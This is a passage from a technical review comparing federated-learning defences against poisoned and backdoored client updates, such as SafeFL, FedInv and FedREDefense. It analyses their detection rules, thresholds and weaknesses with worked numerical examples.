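Pi and colleagues built DynaFed to improve accuracy when client data are uneven, not to catch attackers. The server runs ordinary federated averaging for the first 20 rounds and saves the global models. It stops saving them this early because a longer trajectory would require more communication before the samples were ready, and because the parameters change too little in late rounds to provide much information.

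The server then makes 150 samples by matching segments of five rounds. It averages each target model with two others saved within the segment. The 1,000 outer updates take about an hour on an RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The server reuses the same 150 samples in every later round. It averages the client models as usual, then trains the result briefly on the samples before sending it out.

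The experiments trained a small convolutional network for 200 rounds with 80 clients, 40% of which took part in each round. The table gives test accuracy for federated averaging and then for DynaFed. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of similar objects.

| Dataset | α = 0.01 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
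| FashionMNIST | 74.5% → 87.5% | 81.7% → 89.5% | 89.5% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% → 65.5% | 51.2% → 70.1% | 69.7% → 74.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 31.6% → 48.0% | 45.4% → 55.4% | 55.4% → 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.5% → 30.1% | 26.6% → 36.8% | 39.7% → 42.5% |

The gains are largest where the data are most uneven. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.01$, FedGen reached only 40.2%, less than a point above plain averaging. Pi and colleagues attribute this to FedGen's dependence on the global model's accuracy, which is poor when the data are this uneven. FedMix, in which clients share averages of their data, was the best competing method at 50.5%.

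DynaFed reached 45% accuracy in the same setting after about 22 rounds, within two or three rounds of first using the samples. Federated averaging needed 132 rounds. Saving the global models from ten rounds worked about as well as saving them from 25, and making more than 150 samples helped only slightly. DynaFed still did better when clients trained longer in each round, which lets their models drift further apart. With ten passes over the data per round, federated averaging fell to 29.9% accuracy, while DynaFed reached 59.0%.

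Pi and colleagues checked the matching directly by training a saved model on the artificial samples and, separately, on the same number of randomly chosen real images. Training on the artificial samples left the model about half as far from the target, measured by cosine distance, as training on the real images did. The artificial samples were optimised for this purpose and are unrecognisable as pictures, so the result does not mean that they resemble the clients' data more closely than real images do.

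Nor do Pi and colleagues think that the samples can replace the real data. They give three reasons:

- The two-level optimisation does not reach an exact solution.
- Computing costs keep the artificial dataset much smaller than the real one.
- The inner loop trains a single model on a single dataset, whereas the saved models came from federated averaging, in which clients train separately and the server combines the results.

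The mismatch between the two kinds of training is probably the most serious problem for validation. When data are uneven across clients, each client's model drifts towards its own examples. The saved trajectory includes the effects of this drift, so samples that matched it perfectly would reproduce them too. More computing would help with the optimisation and the size of the dataset, but not with this mismatch.

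### When matched samples could test updates

DynaFed's convergence proof assumes that the artificial samples $S$ and the clients' combined data $D$ give similar gradients:

$$\lVert \nabla L(w, S) - \nabla L(w, D) \rVert \le \delta\, \lVert \nabla L(w, D) \rVert + \epsilon$$

with small $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. A validation set needs the same property. A small update $u$ changes the loss by about $\nabla L(w) \cdot u$, so the samples and the real data disagree about its effect by at most about $(\delta \lVert \nabla L(w, D) \rVert + \epsilon)\,\lVert u \rVert$. If this is small compared with the differences between honest and malicious updates, the server can rely on the samples.

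However, the proof assumes the inequality holds. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Matching encourages similar gradients only along the saved trajectory, and by round 150 the global model may be far from any model saved in the first 20 rounds.

The server keeps training with the same 150 samples until round 200, so the accuracy gains are indirect evidence that the gradients stay useful. But, as with distillation, samples that are good enough for training may be too crude to show which of two client models is better. On CIFAR-100, 150 samples average 1.5 per class. All of DynaFed's clients were honest, so its experiments don't test attack detection.

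*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeFL, in which the server generates 100 samples by trajectory matching and scores each client's model by its loss on them. The server saves the global models from 25 or 30 rounds, matches models 15 rounds apart and runs between 5,000 and 10,000 outer updates. Dou and colleagues argue that the samples need not follow the distribution of the clients' data, provided that malicious and honest models perform differently on them. This goal is more realistic than replacing the real data, but harder to verify in advance, because success against known attacks does not establish that a new attack will raise the loss on the same samples.

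### Inverting each client's update

The server can also apply matching to a single client's update. With one inner step and squared distance, the trajectory-matching objective becomes

$$\lVert (w - \eta \nabla \ell(X, Y; w)) - (w - \eta g) \rVert^2 = \eta^2\, \lVert \nabla \ell(X, Y; w) - g \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient. This is gradient matching. An attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients uses it to reconstruct a client's training examples. Zhao, Sun and colleagues, in *FedInv*, turned the same calculation into a defence. Their server computes a dummy dataset from each client's update and excludes clients whose dummy data look unusual.

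The original attack works on a gradient from one batch, but a federated client returns the result of many steps. If client $n$ makes $E$ passes over $D_n$ examples in batches of $B$, it takes $ED_n/B$ steps. FedInv divides the total change by this number to get the equivalent gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_n = \frac{w_n - w}{E D_n / B}$$

where $w_n$ is the model that the client returns. In the MNIST experiments, 20 clients shared 60,000 images, with $E = 10$ and $B = 100$, so a client with 3,000 images took 300 steps. Strictly speaking, the formula gives an average change in the parameters. Turning this into a gradient would also require a minus sign and division by the learning rate. The server can still compare clients because it treats them all in the same way.

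Averaging over many steps loses a lot of information, as the one-parameter model shows. A client that holds the record $(1, 2)$ and starts from $w = 0$ settles at $w = 2$ long before step 300, so the average change in $w$ is $2/300 = 0.0067$ per step. Even with the correct sign and learning rate, matching this change with a single step gives $xy = 0.067$ instead of 2. Trajectory matching avoids this error by running several steps in its inner loop.

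The equivalent gradients also shrink as the global model converges, which makes the dummy datasets harder to tell apart. FedInv therefore multiplies the equivalent gradient by $s^t$, where $t$ is the round and $s$ a constant that the designer has to tune. The full objective is

$$\hat{x}_n = \arg\min_x \; \big\lVert \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w) - s^t\, \tilde{g}_n \big\rVert^2$$

If $s$ were 1.2, for example, the factor would be about 6 in round 10 and 38 in round 20, when the experiments ended. By round 200 it would be nearly $10^{16}$, so longer training would need an $s$ much closer to 1 or a different rule.

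Deep Leakage from Gradients optimises both the inputs and their labels. FedInv instead draws the labels uniformly at random, fixes them and optimises only the inputs. This spreads the samples over the classes and lets the server compare clients class by class. But the labels don't reflect the client's data. A client with no pictures of shoes can still get dummy samples labelled "shoe", whose pixels merely help to reproduce its update. Finally, the server subtracts the initial noise from each dummy dataset, leaving only the changes made by the optimisation.

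### How FedInv compares clients

FedInv measures the difference between two dummy datasets with the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of numbers, this is the average distance between their values after sorting. The lists $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{2, 5\}$ have a distance of 3, the average of 2 and 4. For clients $i$ and $j$, the server adds up

$$W(i, j) = \sum_c \sum_d \text{Wass}\big(x_i^{c,d},\, x_j^{c,d}\big)$$

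where $x_i^{c,d}$ lists the values of feature $d$, such as one pixel, in client $i$'s dummy samples with label $c$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten labels require 7,840 comparisons for each pair of clients. Since the sum treats every pixel separately, it ignores how pixels combine into shapes.

With $N$ clients, of which at most $F$ are malicious, the server selects updates as follows:

1. For each client, it lists the distances to all the others.
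2. It splits the list into two groups by two-median clustering, which places each value with the nearer of two medians, and keeps the larger group. If this group has more than $N - F$ members, the server drops those furthest from the median.
3. It adds up the remaining distances to obtain the client's score.
4. It splits the clients' scores in the same way and averages only the models in the larger group, again keeping at most $N - F$.

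Zhao and colleagues exclude clients whose scores are too low as well as those whose scores are too high, because malicious clients do not always have the largest distances when the data is uneven.

Because the server keeps at most $N - F$ updates, it discards at least $F$ in every round, even when nobody is attacking. With 20 clients and $F = 8$, the TNR in a round without malicious clients could not exceed 0.60. This may still reduce accuracy only slightly, since FedInv converged about as well as plain averaging when all 20 clients were honest.

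### FedInv's results

The main experiments had 20 clients, eight of them malicious. Zhao and colleagues divided the clients into one group per class and used a non-IID degree of 0.8, meaning that each example went to its class's group with probability 0.8. On MNIST, this put about 80% of each digit's images on two clients. The table compares four defences on MNIST with a small convolutional network. Loss-based rejection is the rule from Fang and colleagues that relies on clean validation data.

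| Attack | MultiKrum | FLTrust | Loss-based rejection | FedInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels (accuracy) | 68.00% | 90.34% | 94.42% | 93.47% |
| Random updates (accuracy) | 94.00% | 93.47% | 94.12% | 94.11% |
| Attack designed against Krum (accuracy) | 0.09% | 93.00% | 93.07% | 94.00% |
| Backdoor in every round (ASR) | 99.84% | 87.17% | 93.23% | 0.07% |
| Scaled backdoor in the last round (ASR) | 47.25% | 1.67% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

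The table does not quite support Zhao and colleagues' claim that FedInv consistently achieves higher accuracy than the other methods. Against untargeted attacks, loss-based rejection did about as well as FedInv, and slightly better when clients flipped their labels. But FedInv matched it without the clean validation data that loss-based rejection had.

FedInv's clear advantage is against the backdoor attack that is repeated in every round. The malicious clients trained on batches in which 8% of the examples had the trigger and a false label, and they did not scale up the result. Loss-based rejection accepted their models because its validation data lacked the trigger. FedInv compared the dummy data reconstructed from the updates and kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.07%. On FashionMNIST, the ASR was 0.92% with FedInv and 88.64% with loss-based rejection.

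These results are impressive, but the experiments were small, and Zhao and colleagues report only one value per setting, with no measure of variation. Results also differed greatly between datasets. Under the same backdoor attack, MultiKrum's ASR was 99.84% on MNIST and 1.34% on FashionMNIST. In another test, some malicious clients sent random updates as decoys so that others could slip a backdoor into the larger group. Zhao and colleagues report that FedInv also withstood this attack.

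FedInv depends on an honest majority because it only compares clients with one another. If 12 of the 20 clients trained with the same trigger, their dummy datasets could form the larger group, and the server would keep the malicious models and discard the honest ones. The server could not detect the mistake, since it never measures any model's performance on a shared validation set. The dummy datasets could not serve as that set because their labels are random and each dataset comes from the update being examined, so a malicious client would influence the data used to test it.

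Inverting every update also requires a lot of computation. One demonstration used 700 optimisation steps for a single client, which would come to 14,000 per round for 20 clients. Inverting each update creates a greater privacy risk than inverting the global model because each dummy dataset relates to one client.

### Reconstruction error as a test

A server can avoid comparing clients by checking whether any small dataset could have produced a given update. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, base their defence on this idea. (Yueqi Xie also worked on DynaFed and is not the Xie who wrote *Zeno*.) For each client, the server runs trajectory matching from the global model $w$ to the client's returned model. It then calculates how much of the update $g_i$ the samples fail to reproduce:

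$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w - g_i \rVert^2}{\lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the model after five training steps on the samples. A perfect reconstruction has an error of 0, and samples that do not move the model at all have an error of 1. Honest updates usually scored between 0 and 0.3, and updates from model-poisoning attacks, which manipulate the parameters directly, between 0.7 and 1.0. The server permanently removes any client whose error exceeds 0.6.

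This test would be useless for the one-parameter model, where any movement could be explained by some record. It can work for a neural network because the server uses only ten samples. Ten CIFAR-10 images have 30,720 pixel values in total, while the network in the experiments had more than a million parameters. If the relation were linear, adjusting those pixel values would leave at least 97% of the squared length of a random update unexplained. Training is not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why arbitrary updates are hard to reproduce. Honest updates are easier to reproduce because real training produced them.

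The server keeps each client's samples from one round to the next and stops optimising as soon as the error falls below 0.6. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 2.4 outer updates per client per round, compared with about 61 without early stopping. New and malicious clients need many more updates.

Xie and colleagues tested seven model-poisoning attacks on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, with 28 malicious clients out of 100 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The server removed every malicious client the first time it took part and never removed an honest one. This held on CIFAR-10 with 72 malicious clients, because each client's error is independent of the others' updates. Under a backdoor attack with updates scaled by three, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.0%, compared with 87.0% for FLTrust, even though FLTrust's server had 500 trusted examples.

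A later comparison by Dou and colleagues found much weaker detection. On CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, FedREDefense had a detection accuracy of 0.75 under a backdoor attack that splits the trigger between clients, while accepting every client would have scored 0.70. With no attackers, FedREDefense rejected 22% of the honest clients.

The choice of network may explain the difference. Dou and colleagues used ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, whereas Xie and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, and ten samples may not reproduce honest training as well in the deeper network. On MNIST, where Dou and colleagues also used a small network, detection accuracy under the same attack was 0.95. But it was 0.99 for ResNet-20 with a different dataset and attack, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. Minghong Fang co-wrote both papers, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is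 less likely. A threshold of 0.6 may need adjusting for each new system, and to do this reliably the server would need updates it knows to be honest.

A more basic limitation is that the server can also reconstruct updates from real training on bad data. In the one-parameter model, the false record $(1, -2)$ moves $w$ from 0 to $-0.2$, the exact reverse of the honest update, and the reconstruction error is zero. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that FedREDefense cannot detect such data poisoning. When malicious clients trained on flipped labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.7% to 53.0%. Attackers who also multiplied their updates by the largest factor that would pass the test, usually between 1 and 2, reduced accuracy to 47.0%.

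Xie and colleagues consider these attacks much less dangerous than the ones their method blocks. They are much less dangerous than the most destructive of those, which left plain averaging close to random guessing, but a loss of almost 15 points is still serious. Both backdoor attacks in their main tests also multiplied the malicious updates by three. A client that trained on images with a trigger and returned the result unscaled, as in FedInv's hardest test, would probably get past their method.

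## Turning reconstructed samples into accept and reject decisions

A client that trains on flipped labels can get past FedREDefense, but its model should still do badly on correctly labelled samples. A server with one shared set of reconstructed samples can test every client's model on them, though it has to decide how bad a result justifies rejection.

### One round at the server

In the defence of Zafar and colleagues, a round runs as follows:

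1. The server sends the global model $w_t$ to the selected clients.
2. While they train, it trains the generator against $w_t$ and generates labelled samples.
3. It collects the clients' models and runs each one on the samples.
4. It gives each client a score, for which higher is better. This is either the accuracy or the loss with a minus sign.
5. It rejects the clients whose scores fall below a threshold.
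6. It averages the remaining models to obtain $w_{t+1}$.

Generating the samples from $w_t$ lets the server use time it would otherwise spend waiting. It also prevents a client's current update from influencing the samples used to test it, although the client's earlier updates may have influenced them.

SafeFL, Dou and colleagues' defence, generates its samples only once, after 25 or 30 rounds. Until then, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages the largest group. A rejection in SafeFL lasts one round, whereas FedREDefense removes a client permanently. Permanent removal is risky when the test makes mistakes, because an honest client with a 5% chance of rejection per round would last only 20 rounds on average.

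### Loss or accuracy

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is. If a client lowers its model's probability for the correct class from 0.99 to 0.55 on every sample, accuracy stays at 100%, but loss rises from 0.01 to 0.60. This may be why Fang and colleagues had more success rejecting updates by loss than by error rate. SafeFL uses loss, which also suits trajectory-matched samples because their labels can be split between classes.

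However, loss has no upper limit, so one client can distort a threshold based on the average. Suppose eight honest clients have a loss of 0.1, a mild attacker has 1.5 and a crude attacker has 20. The average is 2.23, so the mild attacker passes. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so one client among ten can move the average by at most 0.1. A client could also return parameters that make its loss infinite or undefined, so the server should discard such models before it computes anything else.

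### How many samples, and how long to keep them

Zafar and colleagues generate the same number of samples, $q$, for each of the $C$ classes, which gives

$$K = q \cdot C$$

samples in total. With ten classes and $q = 10$, damage to a single class can lower a client's accuracy by at most 0.1. With a hundred classes the limit is 0.01, which the server could easily mistake for ordinary variation between clients.

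SafeFL works badly with small sets of reconstructed samples. Dou and colleagues varied the number of samples under an attack that combined a backdoor with untargeted poisoning. As the number rose from 10 to 150, the share of clients that SafeFL classified correctly rose from 0.72 to 0.98 with one threshold rule and from 0.63 to 0.92 with another. With their default of 30% malicious clients, accepting every client would have scored 0.70.

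Their standard set of 100 samples is also too small to cover some datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so at least half of them are not the most likely label of any sample. This hardly matters when an attack damages the whole model, but the server could miss an attack on one of those classes.

Regenerating the samples every round keeps them in line with what the global model has learned. A fixed set takes less computation, and its scores are easier to compare between rounds, but it may become outdated. On CIFAR-10, SafeFL's server still uses its early samples in round 1,500. These samples seem to remain useful, since Dou and colleagues found that malicious models still had clearly higher losses than benign ones in round 750.

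### Comparing directions

In FLTrust, the server trains on real data to compute a reference update, then trusts clients whose updates point in the same direction. Zafar and colleagues note that generated samples can replace the validation set in any check that needs one, so a server could compute the reference update from generated samples.

The two-feature classifier $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$ shows why this is risky with samples from model inversion. A gradient step on a class 1 example $x$ changes the weights by $\eta(1-p)x$. On the generated sample $(3, 0)$, the step has the direction $(1, 0)$. An honest client with real examples near $(1, 5)$ moves its weights in the direction $(1, 5)$, while a malicious client might choose $(1, -5)$. Both have the same cosine similarity with the reference:

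$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.20$$

FLTrust would therefore give both updates the same trust score. It would also rescale them to the length of the reference, which is tiny because the model already classifies the generated sample with almost complete confidence. The step at $(3, 0)$ has length $0.0074\eta$, compared with $0.61\eta$ at $(1, 5)$, so training would be about 80 times slower. The server would have to set the length in some other way.

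Trajectory-matched samples should make a better reference, at least near the saved trajectory.

Comparing directions can reveal updates that a loss test would miss. For example, a very small step in exactly the wrong direction barely changes the loss but has a cosine similarity of $-1$. One such step does little harm, but many clients could repeat it for many rounds.

### Setting the threshold

Zafar and colleagues compare three rules. One uses a fixed threshold and another uses the mean of the round's scores. The third uses k-means to split the scores into two groups, placing each score with the nearer group mean, and accepts the group that contains the highest score. SafeFL can instead use the median. The table shows which clients each rule rejects in three invented rounds with ten clients, scored by accuracy.

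| Scores | Fixed at 0.90 | Mean | Median | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest clients, 0.91 to 1.00 | Nobody | Five honest | Five honest | Five honest |
| Nine honest, 0.92 to 1.00; attacker at 0.10 | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker and four honest | Attacker |
| Eight honest at 0.95; attackers at 0.88 and 0.05 | Both attackers | Only the attacker at 0.05 | Both attackers | Only the attacker at 0.05 |

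In the round without attackers, the mean is 0.955, so the server rejects half the clients for scoring slightly below average. K-means does the same because it always produces two groups. A single crude attacker then makes the mean rule work well by lowering the mean to 0.874, below every honest score. But in the last round the crude attacker lowers the mean to 0.853, so the server accepts the mild attacker, who scores 0.88. K-means also misses the mild attacker, whose score is much closer to 0.95 than to 0.05.

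The server could apply the mean rule twice. Removing the crude attacker raises the mean to 0.942, so the second pass rejects the mild attacker. But in the round with nine honest clients, a second pass would reject about half of them. Alternatively, the server could accept every client unless the gap between the two groups exceeds a threshold, which someone would have to choose.

The fixed threshold does best in the table only because 0.90 suits these scores. If honest clients scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on a harder task, this threshold would reject them all. Zafar and colleagues found no fixed value that suited every dataset and attack.

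Attack-free rounds can be common when the server samples its clients. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round, a third of the rounds contain no attacker. With 30 malicious clients, only 2% do. This is probably why, on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 100$, the mean rule accepted 96% of honest updates with 30 malicious clients but about 83% with 10.

Ties can also cause trouble, because the algorithm of Zafar and colleagues accepts only scores strictly above the mean. If all ten clients scored 1.00, which could easily happen with accuracy on a small set of samples, it would reject them all. Accepting scores equal to the mean fixes this, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) does so with cosine similarities. That system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret values in it. Proving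 the mean takes little computation. An iterative method gives a more accurate split but takes more computation to prove.

The median rule always rejects about half the clients, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it rejects at least 20 honest ones, so it can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. With no attackers, the limit is 50%. Yet they report 90% to 95% on CIFAR-10 for most attacks and 94% without an attack. The rule as they describe it could not produce these figures unless many clients had exactly the same loss.

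SafeFL's median variant also weights the accepted clients by the inverse of their loss, so a client with a loss of 0.1 counts twice as much as one with a loss of 0.2. The published formula divides by the sum of inverse losses over all clients, including the rejected ones, so the weights would add up to less than one and the model's parameters would shrink every round. Presumably the sum should include only accepted clients.

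The other SafeFL variant groups the losses with mean-shift clustering, which does not fix the number of groups in advance, and keeps the largest group. It can accept everyone when the losses are similar, and it may separate a mild attacker from both the honest clients and a crude attacker. But it relies on honest clients forming the largest group. Keeping the group with the best score instead does not require a majority, but it lets a single client determine which group the server accepts.

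### Honest clients with few classes

All these rules assume that honest clients score well. Suppose a client has only pictures of cats and dogs. After ten passes over them, its model classifies both correctly but gets only 40% of the other eight classes right, because nothing in its data prevents it from forgetting them. On balanced samples its accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 1.00 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.52.$$

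If the other nine clients score 0.90, the mean is 0.862 and the server rejects the client. But the client may hold most of the available pictures of cats and dogs, and averaging would have offset much of the forgetting. The server could instead test the global model with a tenth of the client's update added, which is closer to the update's effect in the average. This would be fairer to an honest client but would also make malicious updates look less harmful.

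Even when each class is scored separately, an attacker who mislabels most classes could produce the same pattern of scores as an honest client that has no examples of those classes.

The server may reject the same client every round, since the client's data do not change. The global model then learns little about the classes that this client holds, and the reconstructed samples of those classes are likely to get worse too. This may partly explain why, on FashionMNIST at $\alpha = 0.1$ with no attack, the mean rule accepted only 36% of honest updates and the global model ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

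Having few classes is less of a problem when every client has few. Dou and colleagues gave every client exactly three classes of CIFAR-10, and SafeFL with mean-shift clustering still classified at least 92% of clients correctly under each of six attacks. If all honest clients have similarly high losses, they can form one group.

### Compute cost

Scoring takes little compute compared with training. Scoring ten client models on 100 samples requires 1,000 forward passes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zafar and colleagues, an average client had 500 images and trained on them ten times, which takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

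Training the generator takes most of the computation. In Zafar and colleagues' method, the server trains it each round until an early-stopping rule is met. The number of iterations is highest in the first rounds, when the global model changes most and its labels are least reliable, and falls sharply as the model settles. When client data are more uneven, training takes more iterations on average and the number falls more slowly. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the global model, so it takes more computation when the model is larger.

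SafeFL reconstructs its samples only once in a training run of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds. Dou and colleagues found that it took only modestly longer in total than federated averaging, while FedREDefense, which reconstructs every client's update, was the slowest method they tested. SafeFL needed up to 22.4 GB of extra storage on the server, an amount they consider reasonable for a data centre.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

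The server has to run each client's model to score it, so it needs the whole model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes some defences that use only part of each model, such as the output layer.

Many federated systems hide individual updates because an update can reveal training data. *Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a common method, secure aggregation with random masks. Suppose two clients have the updates 3 and 5 and agree on the random number 7. The first adds it and sends 10, and the second subtracts it and sends $-2$. The server adds these to get the correct sum, 8, without learning either update. *CQSA* (2026) points out that this also limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients. A model with a random mask added to its parameters would give meaningless results on any sample.

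Kabir and colleagues mention that the server can still test the new global model and reject the whole round if the model does badly. But with 10 malicious clients out of 100 and 10 drawn per round, two thirds of the rounds would contain an attacker. If the test worked perfectly, the server would discard most of the honest clients' updates.

Group testing is a compromise in which the server sees totals for overlapping groups of clients and works out which clients the bad groups have in common. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites FedGT as an example, along with PEAR, which computes similarities between encrypted updates. Reconstructed samples could be used to test each group, although totals for smaller groups hide less about each client's update.

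Clients can also prove facts about their updates without revealing them. But *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that most zero-knowledge schemes support only simple checks, such as a limit on an update's length. A harmful update can still meet such a limit. According to *PriRoAgg* (2024), private versions of more complex rules can leak information, such as the distances between updates in MultiKrum. The paper proposes revealing only statistics that combine many clients.

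SLVR computes validation accuracy without revealing the clients' updates. Each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends them to different members of a committee. The members jointly run the model on validation data and learn only the agreed result. Choi and colleagues validate on the clients' private data, which is also split into shares, but a committee could use reconstructed samples instead. The samples would not need to be secret, but this would simplify only the first layer of the network, because the inputs to every later layer depend on the hidden update.

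The method requires more than half of the committee to be honest. A company that runs all the committee's machines could combine the shares and read every update, so the protection depends on finding several independent operators.

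## What happens to the samples when the global model is already poisoned

The scores that a server or committee computes are only as reliable as the labels on the samples, however private the computation is. In model inversion, those labels come from the global model. If malicious clients have already poisoned that model, the server checks new updates against labels that the attackers influenced.

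### What the score measures

This circularity follows from the definitions alone, without any experiment. Let $c_w(x)$ be the class that a model with parameters $w$ assigns to the input $x$. The server trains its generator until the global model assigns each sample $\hat{x}_i$ to the requested label $y_i$, so $y_i = c_w(\hat{x}_i)$. The accuracy of a client's model $u$ on $K$ such samples is then

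$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[c_u(\hat{x}_i) = y_i\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[c_u(\hat{x}_i) = c_w(\hat{x}_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the share of samples on which the client's model agrees with the global model. The true classes do not appear in it.

A client that returns the global model unchanged therefore scores 100%. If the global model has mislabelled 30% of the samples, a client whose model gets every sample right scores only 70%. (This assumes that the samples have a true class, which is doubtful for images that look like noise.)

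Scoring by loss has the same weakness, and it also gives a malicious client a better score for reinforcing an error than for leaving it alone. If the global model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.90, its loss on that sample is 0.105. A malicious client that raises the probability to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.010.

Agreement with the global model is still a useful test when the model is good, but it becomes unreliable when the model's confident labels are wrong. Cross-entropy favours samples that the global model classifies confidently, and a round of honest training probably changes few of those labels. This may be why, on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 100$, the mean rule of Zafar and colleagues rejected almost every malicious update and still accepted most honest ones.

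Trajectory matching infers its labels from parameter changes, which attackers can also distort. In the one-parameter model, suppose an honest client with the record $(1, 2)$ returns $w = 0.2$ and a malicious client returns $w = -0.6$. The average is $-0.2$, and a sample that reproduces this step must satisfy $xy = -2$. If the server finds $(1, -2)$, the loss on that sample rises from 1.62 to 2.04 when the honest client next moves $w$ from $-0.2$ to 0.02, so the server treats this correction as harmful.

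### Two swapped classes

Suppose poisoning has swapped two of ten classes, so the global model calls cats "dog" and dogs "cat". The server generates equally many samples for each class, and a fifth of them have the wrong label. In the next round, three malicious clients keep the swap and score 100%. Seven honest clients train on correctly labelled pictures, undo the swap and score 80%. The mean is

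$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 80\% = 86\%,$$

so the mean rule rejects every honest client and averages the three malicious models. The next round's samples will have the same wrong labels.

The exact numbers hardly matter. If all honest clients score the same and at least one malicious client scores higher, the mean lies between the two scores. One attacker among ten clients is enough, and honest clients that only partly undo the swap still fail. Other rules give different results in the same round:

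| Rule | Clients accepted |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 75% | All ten |
| Fixed threshold at 90% | The three malicious clients |
| Mean | The three malicious clients |
| Two groups, keeping the one with the best score | The three malicious clients |
| Largest group | The seven honest clients |

Keeping the largest group works because most clients are honest, but validation data were supposed to remove the server's need for an honest majority.

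When data is uneven, the swap can persist through a round with no attackers. Suppose six of ten honest clients have pictures of cats and dogs, so their models undo the swap and score 80%. The other four have neither animal, so their models keep the swap. If those models also retain everything else, they score 100%. The mean is 88%, and the server rejects the six clients below it, which are the only ones whose data could repair the model.

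A clean global model would have produced correctly labelled samples, which would have exposed the label swap when it first appeared. The attackers therefore have to introduce the swap gradually, or before the samples are good enough to expose it.

### Slow drift

Suppose the test lets through only changes that affect at most 2% of the global model's labels in a round. The server then generates new samples from the changed model, so the next 2% counts from there. Ten rounds are enough to change 20% of the labels, as many as the swap affects. For any fixed collection of inputs, if consecutive global models disagree on at most a share $\tau$, then

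$$\text{disagreement}(w_0, w_T) \le T\tau,$$

and with $\tau = 0.02$ this limit rules out nothing after 50 rounds.

Honest clients push back, however, as long as the server accepts them. In the one-parameter model with the record $(1, 2)$ and a step size of 0.1, an honest client moves $w$ by $0.1(2 - w)$ towards the correct value of 2. Let three of ten clients be malicious, and let each reduce $w$ by 0.1 per round, the most that the test allows. The average change is

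$$0.07(2 - w) - 0.03,$$

which reaches zero at $w \approx 1.57$. The model ends up worse, but the drift stops there. If the test allowed reductions of 0.5, the drift would stop only at about $-0.14$, where every prediction has the wrong sign.

Samples that the server made early and kept would reveal the accumulated change, which is an argument for SafeFL's fixed set.

### The first rounds

Zafar and colleagues' algorithm has no warm-up period, so in round one it trains the generator against a model with random parameters, whose labels are meaningless.

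A two-feature classifier might start with the random weights $(0.1, -0.3)$. A search for a class 1 sample that starts at the origin moves in the direction of the weights and reaches, say, $(3, -9)$, where the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.95. The real examples of class 1 lie near $(1, 5)$. An honest client that trains on them might return the weights $(0.35, 0.95)$.

| Model | Probability of class 1 at the real example $(1, 5)$ | Probability of class 1 at the generated sample $(3, -9)$ |
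|---|---|---|
| Random global model | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Honest client's model | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

The server would reject this client for having learned. A client that returned the random weights unchanged would pass.

The defence still worked on evenly distributed data. At $\alpha = 100$, the mean rule had a TPR of 1.00 under every attack. With 30% malicious clients, a run of 200 rounds contains about 600 malicious updates. A TPR that rounds to 1.00 means the server missed at most three of them, as many as it would have missed in about two rounds by choosing at random.

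The attacks were crude, though. Clients that reversed their updates also multiplied them by five, and clients with flipped labels multiplied theirs by four. Updates that large probably score badly on almost any samples, including meaningless ones. These results therefore give little evidence about an attacker who makes small changes from the first round.

With very uneven data, some runs failed completely. On MNIST at $\alpha = 0.1$, with 30% of clients flipping labels, the mean rule rejected 88% of malicious updates and accepted 81% of honest ones, yet the final accuracy was 0.11. A model that predicts "1" for every test image would score about the same. With 20% malicious clients, the rule rejected only slightly more of the malicious updates (92%), but the accuracy was 0.98.

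When 10% of clients sent a negative multiple of the estimated average honest update, the rule that splits the scores into two groups had a TPR of 1.00 and a TNR of 0.84, but the final accuracy was again 0.11. A high average detection rate therefore does not guarantee a usable model. Circularity could explain why a model never recovers from an early mistake, or a single large update may leave the network in a state where further training has no effect. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they do not include the round in which accuracy collapsed.

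Dou and colleagues recognise that malicious updates could corrupt the early global models and the samples made from them. SafeFL therefore keeps only the largest group of client models in its first 25 or 30 rounds. In their experiments, the attackers were active in every round, but the variant with mean-shift clustering still classified at least 94% of clients correctly under four attacks on each of five datasets.

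However, the grouping relies on an honest majority. All clients took part in every round of those experiments, so the 30% who were malicious could never outnumber the rest. If the server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, malicious clients would have about a 63% chance of forming a majority at least once in 25 rounds. One bad round might not ruin the trajectory, but any lasting error stays in the samples, which the server uses for the remaining 1,475 rounds on CIFAR-10.

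### What a backdoor does to the samples

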